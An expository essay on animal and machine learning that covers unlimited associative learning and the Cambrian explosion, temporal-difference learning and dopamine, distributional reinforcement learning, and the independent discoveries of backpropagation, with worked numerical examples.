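A sea slug that learns to expect a shock only strengthens a reaction it already had, pulling in its gill when touched. A honeybee can learn that a pattern it has never seen before means food. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka think this difference marks a major transition in animal evolution. They argued in a 2010 paper that associative learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion, and set out the full theory in a 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. On their account, the first associative learning was limited to fairly few links, and an open-ended form, which they call unlimited associative learning, evolved from it later. They mainly use the capacity for this open-ended learning as a sign that an animal is conscious.

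"Unlimited" means that an animal could learn far more associations than it ever will, not that it can learn anything. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, compare this with DNA, which can form far more sequences than organisms will ever carry. Suppose an animal can tell apart ten colours, ten shapes, ten smells and ten textures. That gives it 40 single features to learn about, but 10,000 combinations of a colour, a shape, a smell and a texture, most of which it will never meet.

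### The five criteria

The book lists three criteria for unlimited associative learning: learning about compound stimuli, learning about novel stimuli, and second-order conditioning. The 2020 paper adds learning across a time gap and flexible revaluation.

An animal meets the first criterion if it learns about a compound as a whole. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, describe a test in which two stimuli each predict something bad alone but something good together. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about compounds, but nobody has shown that the roundworm *C. elegans* can do more than learn about each feature separately. However, an animal could pass this test by simple adding. If each stimulus adds 1 to a total and the animal approaches only when the total passes 1.5, it will approach the pair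 but neither stimulus alone. The test is harder if each stimulus means food but the pair means none, because the animal then has to respond to either one but not to both. Simple adding can't produce that response, but some human dendrites can.

The second criterion, novelty, requires an animal to learn about a stimulus that triggered no reflex and predicted nothing before training. On this account, *Aplysia* fails because its learning depends on existing reflexes. But most of the sea anemones that learned to retract in response to a light had ignored it before training, so novelty alone probably doesn't separate simple learners from advanced ones.

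In second-order conditioning, an animal learns about a new signal from one it has already learned. A rat that has learned that a tone means food is shown a light followed by the tone, without any food, and begins to react to the light. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, stress that animals can link events this way without ever experiencing them together. Experiments need good controls to demonstrate this. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* reports an experiment in which fly larvae smelled a new odour either together with one previously paired with sugar or separately from it. They liked the new odour more if the two had come together, but the same difference appeared in larvae that had had no chance to link the first odour with sugar, so it was not in itself evidence of second-order conditioning. According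 to Birch and colleagues, adult flies and honeybees have passed tests of this kind with odours.

Learning across a time gap is called trace conditioning. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal hears a sound and then gets a shock after 1 to 60 seconds of silence. Usually a day later, the researchers play the sound in a different chamber and measure how much the animal freezes. The fading trace at a synapse can bridge a short gap, but if it halves every second, only about a thousandth is left after ten seconds. A trace that faded more slowly would also mark everything else that happened in the meantime. Learning across a long gap is therefore better evidence of a separate memory system. The evidence from bees is uncertain because an odour may linger after the experimenter stops delivering it.

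To test flexible revaluation, experimenters teach a rat to press a lever for a particular food, and later make the rat ill after it eats that food somewhere else. They then let the rat press the lever again but give it no food. If it presses less, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with the food's new value. An animal that had only strengthened the habit of pressing would keep pressing until it had new experience with the lever.

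### The architecture behind it

*The learning-consciousness connection* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2021), a reply to critics, sketches the minimum they think evolution needed to produce unlimited associative learning. In this proposal, four specialised systems handle the senses, movement, memory and value, and each has two-way connections to a central unit that forms associations.

Suppose a fish finds that a round, black, hard object is edible. Its sensory system combines the colour, shape and texture into one pattern, and its value system registers the food. The central unit compares the food with what the fish expected and strengthens the link between the pattern and biting in proportion to the difference. The memory system stores the pattern, so next time the sight of the object alone makes the fish bite.

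The value system has to be general because second-order conditioning lets any learned pattern act as a reward for further learning. It also has to track the animal's needs, since water is worth much more to a thirsty animal than to one that has just drunk.

Bronfman and colleagues match these functions to the cortex and hippocampus of mammals, the mushroom bodies and central complex of insects, and the vertical and superior frontal lobes of octopuses. This is only modest support, because most large brains have some region that combines the senses and another that stores memories. The 2021 reply also concedes that a network with only one-way connections could in theory learn in the same way, but says there is no reason to think one could realistically have evolved. Engineers may therefore not need this architecture even if animals did.

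### Three origins, or one

Birch and colleagues attribute unlimited associative learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They tentatively exclude sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms. This distribution suggests that it evolved three separate times. Bronfman and colleagues place the vertebrate and arthropod origins in the middle of the Cambrian and the cephalopod origin about 250 million years later.

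Our existence required only the vertebrate origin, so the other two are evidence of how easy the step was. Suppose that 30 other lineages could already learn simple associations. The probability that at least two of them would develop unlimited associative learning is about 82% if each had a one in ten chance, but about 0.04% if each had a one in a thousand chance. That outcome is about 1,900 times as likely if the step was the easier one. If the three groups acquired this learning separately, it was not a hard step for animals that already had neurons and simple conditioning.

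The count of three origins is less certain if the insect structures are homologous to parts of the vertebrate brain, as Bronfman and colleagues think likely. The common ancestor may then already have had this kind of learning. In that case it evolved only once, our existence required that one origin, and many lineages later lost the ability. Octopuses are the best case for a separate origin because their relatives have small brains. But biologists have tested few of those relatives thoroughly, so some may also have the ability.

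The step would matter more if it accounted for much of what looks like reasoning in animals. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022) argues that this kind of learning could explain how animals pass the standard tests of causal reasoning. If that is right, some clever animals may have needed fewer further evolutionary innovations than their behaviour suggests.

### Learning as a cause of the Cambrian explosion

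An animal that learns can start eating a new food or living in a new place without waiting for its genes to change. Natural selection then favours descendants whose bodies suit the new habit. Learning could also have intensified the arms race between predators and prey. In *The Transition to Experiencing*, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2007) suggested that a process like this fuelled the Cambrian explosion.

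Learning can also harm an animal. If it learns to fear a vibration that only sometimes means a predator, it will have many false alarms, and an animal that is always alarmed wastes energy and becomes ill more often. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore expect active forgetting and limits on the stress response to have evolved once animals could learn well.

Birch and colleagues admit that no experiment can test whether learning drove the Cambrian explosion. Instead, they propose testing whether the gene networks for learning, stress and forgetting evolved together. One of their critics, Jon Mallatt, doubts that even this is testable. A positive result would support the idea that learning had drawbacks, but it would provide little evidence about what caused the explosion.

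Bronfman and colleagues make a more direct prediction, that the fossil record will show the most diversification in groups with unlimited associative learning that interacted with other such animals. Arthropods fit this well. Cephalopods provide no support for it, because Bronfman and colleagues think they acquired the ability long after the Cambrian explosion. Evidence that groups without this learning diversified just as fast in the Cambrian would count against the theory. This is hard to test because fossils don't show how an animal learned, and researchers have to guess from its living relatives or from rare traces of its brain.

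The chemistry of learning may be much older than the Cambrian explosion. Neuroscience News reports that a team led from the University of Leicester dated the genes for making and detecting signals such as serotonin and dopamine to about 650 million years ago, more than 100 million years before the Cambrian. Learning could still have been necessary for the explosion, but something else would have to explain the delay. Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that simple learning came first and open-ended learning later, though the genes don't show when open-ended learning evolved.

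Others explain the explosion differently. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that fast animals may have benefited less from learning than from reacting well in the moment and distinguishing the effects of their own movements from outside events. Birch and colleagues accept that he could be right. Chipman's *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity* describes the explosion as a cascade of linked events, each with many causes. He also thinks brains were important, but for a different reason. BFHU's *What If the Brain Came First?* explains his proposal that some lineages evolved genetic instructions for organising a complex nervous system and then reused them to build complex bodies. Learning probably contributed to the explosion, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

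### Is it one ability, and where does it begin?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who later wrote with Ginsburg and Jablonka, objected in a review of their book that nobody had tested any animal for the full set of abilities that make up unlimited associative learning (Birch 2019, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*). Honeybees had learned about new compound patterns by sight and shown second-order conditioning by smell, but nobody had looked for second-order conditioning with new compounds. Ginsburg and Jablonka also count indirect signs, such as learning about numbers or finding a route, whose relation to those abilities is unclear.

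The 2020 paper that Birch co-wrote is still open to this objection. It cites separate tests of rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, and calls it very plausible that these animals have the full set. Even if they do, four kinds of animal are a small sample from which to judge most vertebrates. Fly larvae failed at second-order conditioning, which suggests that a species may have the ability at one stage of life and lack it at another.

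Birch and colleagues reply that the abilities belong together because they depend on each other. To compare two patterns, an animal has to keep one in memory while it examines the other, and it needs the same kind of memory to link events separated by a gap in time. They predict that an injury that impairs one ability will impair others. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so researchers could check whether it also disrupts the other abilities. The pond snail *Lymnaea* is a possible exception, since it has shown second-order conditioning with tastes even though the theory tentatively excludes snails like it. One exception can't refute the theory, because Birch and colleagues predict only a correlation, but several would suggest that the abilities are separate skills.

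The boundary with simple conditioning may not be sharp either. In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) treat compound learning as a form of chunking, in which an animal combines elements into larger units. They argue that evolution gradually tuned this process to each species' way of life. Birch and colleagues expect borderline cases and compare the start of consciousness to a dimmer switch. If the boundary is gradual, "transition" is a less fitting word, and a hard step is less likely because selection could have improved this learning a little at a time.

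### What trained networks can do

Artificial networks have most of these abilities, but at different times. They can learn during training, when an algorithm adjusts their weights, or within a prompt, when the weights stay fixed and the model uses what it has just read. Getting a deployed model to retain what it learns is a separate problem.

*The New Associationism* (2026) compares training a language model to predict text with classical conditioning, because the model's internal states come to match regularities in its input. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that increase a reward, is closer to learning the consequences of actions. Networks with a hidden layer can learn about compound stimuli, including the harder case where a pair of stimuli predicts the opposite of what each predicts alone. Engineers also use trace conditioning as a standard test. In the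 version that *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, a program has to predict a signal that comes several steps after a cue while ignoring distractors.

Associations that change are a better test of flexibility. Peck (2026) found that people pick up conflicting visual associations even when the context changes with little or no warning. Networks with internal memory did the same task without being given the context, and those that started with moderately varied weights became sensitive to the context. *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) used Pavlovian conditioning to train an image network and tested whether it acquired associations, but not whether it could unlearn them.

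Suppose a prompt says that a "dax" always comes before a "blick", and that blicks are dangerous. A good language model can work out that a dax is a warning, even though both words are new to it. If a later sentence says that blicks are now harmless, the model can change its answer at once. Intervening text matters little as long as the earlier text is still in the prompt. These abilities resemble learning about novel stimuli, second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and revaluation, but being told a rule in words is much easier than discovering it, as an animal must. A fairer comparison would give the model only a series of examples, and language models can often learn from those too.

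After deployment, a model usually loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends. Developers can save notes for later prompts, but the notes have to be found and reread. They can also train the model again, but new training can damage older knowledge. A honeybee changes its synapses as it forages and keeps those changes. This is the clearest difference between these systems and animals, but it has little to do with the five criteria, since *Aplysia* also forms lasting memories. A programmer can easily change a weight after deployment, but it is hard to choose changes that add something useful without damaging what the network already knows.

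Ginsburg and Jablonka don't claim that their theory sets a limit on AI. In *The origin of consciousness*, they say that the game-playing program MuZero has a superhuman ability to learn but is not conscious. Birch and colleagues also accept that people might build unlimited associative learning into machines that lack the features it depended on in animals.

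## Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

A rule that strengthens links between things that occur together can't explain blocking, in which a cue that already predicts food keeps an animal from learning about a second cue presented with it. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. Computer scientists later extended this idea to events that unfold over time, and neuroscientists then found that some brain cells behave much as the extended rule predicts.

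### Learning from surprise

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each cue has a strength V, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × (reward − total expectation)

where α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose α is 0.5, the food is worth 1, and the light has reached a strength of 1. When the tone joins the light, the total expectation is already 1, so the error is 0 and the tone learns nothing. The rule also makes a less obvious prediction. If the light and the tone each reach 1 separately, and the rat then gets both together with the usual food, the expectation is 2 and the error is −1. Each cue drops to 0.5, although food came every time. Rats do respond less to each cue after this treatment.

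The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published almost the same rule in 1960, for a device that learned to classify patterns. The device changed each weight by α × (correct output − actual output) × input, which is called the delta rule. The two formulas are the same if an input is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent.

Sutton and Barto (1987) say in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that the match shouldn't be surprising, because psychologists and engineers faced similar demands. That seems right, since reducing the squared error in small steps leads directly to this rule. Dawson (2008) cautions, however, that a network and a model of conditioning can be formally equivalent and still predict different results in some experiments.

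The rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it can't explain why the time between a cue and a reward affects learning so much. It also gets second-order conditioning wrong. Suppose the light has a strength of 1 and the rat now hears a new tone followed by the light, without any food. The expectation is 1 and the reward is 0, so the tone's strength falls from 0 to −0.5. According to the rule, the tone should become a sign that no food is coming, but animals at first come to treat it as a sign of food.

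### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton and Barto divided the trial into moments. At each moment, the learner predicts all the reward still to come, and later rewards count for less:

V(now) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the next step, r₂ the reward in the step after that, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Everything after r₁ equals γ × (r₂ + γr₃ + …), and the part in brackets is what an accurate learner will predict one step later. Accurate predictions therefore satisfy V(now) = r₁ + γV(next). When they don't, the difference is the temporal-difference error:

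δ = reward + γ × next prediction − current prediction

The learner changes its current prediction by α × δ. It can do this without waiting for the end of the trial or remembering which predictions to correct.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a short delay, a monkey gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at 0. The other predictions also start at 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1, which raises the prediction during the delay to 0.5. On the second trial, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 as the delay begins. This rise is an error, which raises the prediction at the light to 0.25. On the third trial, the light therefore produces an error as soon as it comes on.

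| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the delay begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 20, juice withheld | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

On every trial with juice, the errors add up to 1 (apart from rounding), but as training proceeds they move from the juice to the light. If the juice is withheld once training is complete, the learner's prediction is 1 but the reward is 0, so the error at that moment is −1.

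The same formula handles second-order conditioning. When the new tone leads to the light, the reward is 0 but the next prediction is 1, so the error is 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.5. The light then loses its value because no food follows it, and eventually the tone does too, matching the rise and fall seen in animals.

An earlier version of Sutton and Barto's model had also made the new prediction that blocking would fail if the new cue started earlier than the old one. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this in rabbits that learned to close an inner eyelid before a puff of air, and blocking failed as predicted.

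Temporal-difference learning can also guide actions. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later. Once its predictions are fairly accurate, predicted reward drops at the turn itself, so the rat can immediately become less likely to repeat that choice. This assigns credit over time much better than plain repetition. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro combined the method with an artificial network in a program that learned backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions, and eventually played about as well as the best human players.

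### What dopamine neurons do in monkeys

When Ranulfo Romo and Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain as monkeys reached into a box, the neurons responded to food rather than to the reach. One might have expected them to control movement, because people with Parkinson's disease lose these neurons and have trouble moving. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) reports that over 80% of the recorded neurons fired a burst when a monkey touched food, but not when it touched a bare wire. After the monkeys learned that the opening of the box's door meant food, 77% fired when the door opened and no longer responded to the food.

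Montague and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error by firing faster than normal when the error is positive and slower when it is negative. They simulated a light followed 13 time steps later by juice. Over about 60 trials, the largest error moved from the juice to the light, and whenever they withheld the juice, the error turned negative at the time the juice was due. In the real recordings, a neuron's firing rate similarly dropped when a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice.

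The simulation also explained how the neurons responded in tasks where one light indicated which lever to use and a second indicated when to move. If the second light always came exactly one second after the first, the neurons of trained monkeys did not respond to it. If the interval varied between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, the neurons kept responding. The monkeys could not predict exactly when the second light would come, so its arrival still produced a prediction error.

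Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) brought this interpretation to a wider audience in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. They report that 55% to 80% of dopamine neurons give each of these responses. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth don't cause the same bursts, so the neurons seem to signal errors in predicting rewards rather than in predicting all important events.

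The weakest part of the theory is how it represents time. To predict when juice will arrive, the model has to track how long ago the light came on. Montague and colleagues gave it a separate signal for every time step after the light, but nobody knew how a brain would do this. Their model predicted that if juice came early, the neurons would fire a burst immediately, and their firing would then dip at the time juice usually came. Experiments confirmed the burst but not the dip. One can repair the model by assuming that early juice cancels the rest of the prediction, which is reasonable but gives the theory another adjustable part.

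Recordings alone also can't show that dopamine causes learning. Researchers later made selected neurons sensitive to light, which let them trigger bursts on command. In 2009 Tsai and colleagues found that mice came to prefer the side of a chamber where light made their dopamine neurons fire. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used blocking for a stricter test. They triggered bursts in rats when a fully expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a new cue that they would otherwise have ignored. This result is expected if dopamine bursts signal surprise. But a burst might instead act as an extra reward, which would also surprise the rat, so the result doesn't prove that natural bursts carry a temporal-difference error.

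### How independent the discoveries were

Starkweather and Uchida describe temporal-difference learning as a theory from computer science that matches the activity of dopamine neurons exceptionally well. This makes it sound as if engineers and evolution found the same algorithm independently. Independent discovery would be good evidence that such algorithms are easy to find.

Sutton and Barto, however, developed their method from a model of animal conditioning, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that data on how animals learn predictions originally inspired the algorithm. Engineers had therefore seen how evolved learning behaves, but not how the brain produces it.

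Some of the ideas behind temporal-difference learning also came from outside the study of conditioning. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman solved control problems by relating the value of each state to the value of the next. The temporal-difference error measures how far a system's estimates depart from that relation. A learning machine that John Andreae designed in the 1960s and John Holland's "bucket-brigade" algorithm both passed credit back from later steps to earlier ones. Engineers would probably have reached something like temporal-difference learning without the conditioning experiments, though perhaps later.

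Schultz's laboratory made the monkey recordings before anyone had interpreted dopamine this way, so the recordings were independent of the algorithm. But the algorithm shaped the interpretation, because Montague and colleagues already had it and chose assumptions about time and baseline firing that let it fit the data. Reviewers evidently didn't find the link obvious, since Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the 1996 paper had been rejected seven times.

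The earlier match, between Widrow and Hoff's rule and Rescorla and Wagner's, is a better example of independent discovery. The engineers published first, and the psychologists were trying to explain blocking. Even these discoveries were not fully independent, because Widrow and Hoff modelled their device on a neuron and borrowed the language of reward and punishment. But their rule can be derived from the mathematics of reducing an error, without any knowledge of animals.

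Engineers have the algorithm whether or not they borrowed it, but the borrowing matters for judging whether they would find other things that brains do. Psychologists could work out a good deal about prediction errors by watching what animals learned, but a rule for adjusting synapses deep inside the brain might leave few clues in behaviour.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward, so it can't distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published distributional reinforcement learning, a method that predicts how likely each amount of reward is. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes how deep learning made the approach popular before researchers suggested that dopamine neurons might use it.

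One version of temporal-difference learning uses many predictors, each with its own learning rates for good and bad surprises. Each settles where its upward and downward corrections balance. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor with equal learning rates settles around 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles around 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles around 2.5. If the reward is then 6, the three predictors have errors of +1, −1.5 and +3.5, respectively. Together, the predictions describe the range of possible rewards.

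In 2020 Will Dabney and his colleagues reported this pattern in dopamine neurons of mice that received rewards of varying size. The same reward could make some neurons fire more and others less. Neurons can differ for many unrelated reasons, but those that reacted relatively strongly to good surprises also tended to need a larger reward before they fired above their normal rate, which is more convincing evidence. According to DeepMind's announcement, the machine method had already brought significant improvements and might explain several puzzling features of how the brain learns from reward.

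This is a stronger case of convergence than temporal-difference learning, because the engineers were trying to improve performance, not imitate dopamine. But the discovery was not completely separate, because the new method extends temporal-difference learning, which was partly inspired by animal learning, and people who already knew the method looked for it in the brain. If the finding holds up, the independent part is the idea of learning a range of outcomes with predictors that differ in optimism.

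### Rival accounts of dopamine

In 2022 Jeong and colleagues challenged the standard theory more directly. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In their model, ANCCR, the animal compares how often a cue preceded the reward with how often the cue occurred overall. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this model signals that an event is causally linked to reward, not that a prediction was wrong.

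An animal can get the same information by looking back from a reward as by looking forward from a cue. Suppose a mouse sees 20 lights and gets 10 rewards in an hour, and a light comes just before 8 of the rewards. By Bayes' rule, the share of lights that lead to reward is 0.8 × 10/20, or 40%. The mouse can calculate this when a reward arrives, without updating a prediction at every moment. This could save a lot of work if rewards are rare and most of what the animal sees is irrelevant.

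The best evidence for this account may come from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which reports that the amount learned per reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, the animal learns about ten times as much from each, so it needs the same total time to learn. This held across a 20-fold difference in the number of experiences. Ordinary temporal-difference learning ignores the time between trials, so it can't explain this pattern. One could make its learning rate depend on the time between rewards, but the retrospective theory explains the pattern more naturally.

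Other results favour the standard theory. After animals had learned that a cue predicted reward, Qian and colleagues gave them extra rewards. The response to the original cue weakened more when these rewards were unannounced than when a second cue announced them. Temporal-difference learning can explain this because unannounced rewards increase the reward expected between cues, so the original cue raises that expectation by less. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, the animals learn to associate them with that cue instead. On a simple retrospective account, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response by similar amounts, because neither follows the original cue.

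*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly the same. Every cued reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association. This is possible, since animals do generalise between cues that lead to the same reward, but it is an extra assumption that needs its own test. The dispute is unresolved, and dopamine could carry more than one kind of signal.

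Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 add to the standard theory without replacing it. Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, signals an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the animal did and what it was expected to do, regardless of reward. If a mouse goes left at a certain sound on 60% of trials, going left again gives an error of 0.4, which strengthens the habit. This signal can make a repeated action automatic whether or not it is useful, so the animal still needs another way to learn which actions bring reward.

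Masset and colleagues reported that different dopamine neurons discount future reward at different rates. With a discount of 0.5 per step, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after two steps are both worth 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62. Neurons with different discounts can therefore distinguish rewards that have the same value under a single discount. A programmer can run predictors with different discounts side by side. Even if temporal-difference learning describes dopamine poorly, the alternatives proposed so far are also short procedures that run on a computer.

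### Dopamine in insects

In mammals, dopamine bursts usually act like a reward. In 2009 Claridge-Chang and colleagues activated a group of dopamine neurons in fruit flies, and the flies learned to avoid an odour as if it had come with an electric shock. Biologists have since found other dopamine neurons in flies that signal reward. Honeybees also use octopamine, a related chemical, to signal sugar. Montague and colleagues used the same prediction error to model how bumblebees choose flowers, but modelling the bees' choices well doesn't show which chemical carries the signal.

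Insects and vertebrates both use dopamine to drive learning in other neurons, but what is learned depends on which neurons release it and where. Their common ancestor may already have used dopamine for learning, with the two lineages later putting it to different uses, or each lineage may have adapted it for learning separately. It is even less clear whether temporal-difference learning arose more than once. The detailed evidence for it comes from mammals, namely monkeys, rats and mice. Flies and honeybees show second-order conditioning, as temporal-difference learning predicts, but other learning rules could also produce it.

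### Where the reward comes from

Temporal-difference learning needs a reward to predict, but its formula doesn't specify what counts as one. Evolution gave animals innate rewards, such as sweet tastes, warmth, and relief from pain. In engineered systems, as Schultz and colleagues point out, the design goals determine the equivalents of reward and punishment. Engineers have the update rule, but it doesn't give them the innate reward signals that make it useful to an animal.

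These signals are more complicated than a score in a game. For example, Schultz and colleagues note that a learner with a single error signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The brain probably has many systems for judging what is good or bad, rather than a single master reward. Dopamine neurons also respond to new things, though usually only the first few times they appear. This could encourage an animal to explore before it has any evidence that exploring brings rewards.

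These reward signals are unlikely to have been a hard step, although evolution had a long time to tune them. A crude preference for food is useful on its own, and selection could have gradually improved it and added others. Engineers also don't need to copy them all. A backgammon program can learn using only the result of each game as its reward, and a developer who can't write down a goal can train a network on people's judgments of good and bad results. Choosing rewards is harder for a machine that has to learn on its own in the open world, where a bad choice can teach it the wrong thing. An animal's innate rewards also help determine what it pays attention to and practises, so some of its apparent learning ability may come from a good choice of what to learn about rather than from a powerful learning rule.

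## How often engineers found the same learning rules

The delta rule works when every weight feeds directly into the output, because the learner can compare the output with the correct answer. It can't train hidden units, the ones between input and output, because nobody supplies a correct answer for them. Backpropagation can train them, and almost all large AI models learn with it. At least half a dozen people discovered it separately between about 1960 and 1987, often while working on something other than AI.

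### Backpropagation with one hidden unit

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output y. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w and subtracts 1. It then passes the total, a, through a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), to give its activity h. The output is h times a second weight v. Suppose that x is 2, w is 0.5, v is 2, and the correct output is 0. The forward pass gives

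a = 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0
h = σ(0) = 0.5
y = 2 × 0.5 = 1

A common measure of error, E, is half the squared difference between the output and the correct output, which here is ½ × (1 − 0)² = 0.5. The backward pass then starts at the output and calculates how fast E changes with each quantity.

1. For the output y, the rate is the difference from the correct output, which is 1.
2. For the weight v, it is 1 × h = 0.5.
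3. For the hidden activity h, it is 1 × v = 2.
4. For the total a, it is 2 times the slope of the curve at that point, which is 0.25, giving 0.5.
5. For the weight w, it is 0.5 × x = 1.

The learner subtracts a small fraction of these rates from the weights. With a fraction of 0.1, v falls from 2 to 1.95 and w falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The new weights give an output of about 0.88 and an error of about 0.39.

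Each step of backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. But a large network has many routes from a weight to the output. With ten hidden layers of ten units each, there are ten billion routes from one input to one output, although they use only 920 connections. Backpropagation adds up the effects at each unit before moving back a layer, so it visits each connection only once. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, objects to calling backpropagation just the chain rule, because it is an efficient way of applying the rule and there are many inefficient ones.

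One can also find these rates by changing each weight slightly and measuring how the error changes. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the error from 0.5 to about 0.51, which gives the same rate of 1. But this takes an extra run of the network for every weight, or a million extra runs for a million weights. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once built a learning machine that estimated rates this way, one at a time. It never worked well, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*.

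Backpropagation gets all the rates with about as much computation as three runs, however many weights there are. The mathematician Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that every operation in the forward pass has a matching operation in the backward pass that takes a similar amount of computation. For example, multiplying v by h takes one multiplication going forward and two going back (steps 2 and 3), so three in total. The method has to store or recompute intermediate values such as h, so it uses more memory. It needs so little computation only because training reduces performance to a single number. Differentiating a thousand separate results could take up to a thousand times as much.

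### Who found it, and what they wanted it for

| Date | Discoverer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | How best to control a system over time |
| About 1965 | Ostrovskii | Models of chemical processes |
| 1960s | Hachtel and colleagues | Design of electronic circuits |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors in long calculations |
| About 1971 | Paul Werbos | A mathematical model of the mind, and later political forecasts |
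| 1980 | Speelpenning | Software that writes efficient code for derivatives |
| 1982 | David Rumelhart | Networks with hidden units |
| 1985 | Yann LeCun and, separately, David Parker | Networks with hidden units |
| 1987 | Andreas Griewank | A colleague's challenge about the cost of derivatives |

Kelley and Bryson worked in control theory, which was important to the space and missile races. A small change in a rocket's thrust affects the rest of its flight, so they worked backwards from the end of the flight to find how much each earlier adjustment mattered. Their method passed this information from each stage to the one before. It did not handle links that skip stages, or save work when most of the possible links are missing. But Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, showed that training a neural network can be written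 as a standard control problem.

Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how a rounding error at each step of a calculation affects the final result. This is mathematically the same as asking how each unit affects a network's error. His 1970 thesis was in Finnish and didn't present the method as an efficient way to calculate derivatives. The thesis attracted little interest until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

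Liu, who draws on interviews with many of the people involved, reports that Werbos arrived at backpropagation by trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. Freud had suggested that if A causes B, emotional charge flows back from B to A in proportion to the strength of the link. Werbos's committee at Harvard first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a doctorate. He used it in his 1974 thesis to fit a model of nationalism, and in 1982 he published a proposal to train neural networks with it.

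Rumelhart, a psychologist, wanted to extend the delta rule to hidden units. He first treated the units as linear, calculated the changes, and then restored the nonlinearity. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it wouldn't work, because hidden units that start with the same weights all receive the same changes and never come to differ. Random starting weights fix this. Hinton also expected the network to get stuck at settings that no small change would improve, and he came back to the method only after more than a year of trouble with a rival one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features of a task. They cited LeCun's paper of the year before. Parker's version appeared in an MIT technical report.

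### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher, credits Linnainmaa with publishing the efficient, general method first. He complains that several people who republished it in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, even in later surveys. Liu answers that Linnainmaa's thesis had almost no influence, and gives the most credit to Werbos, who found the method early and whose work reached other neural network researchers.

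Rumelhart said that he hadn't known about Werbos's work and that there had been at least three independent discoveries. He conceded that his group should perhaps have searched the literature better. According to Synced (2020), Hinton wrote that press reports calling him the inventor were "completely wrong". Even Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the 1986 paper with helping to popularize the method.

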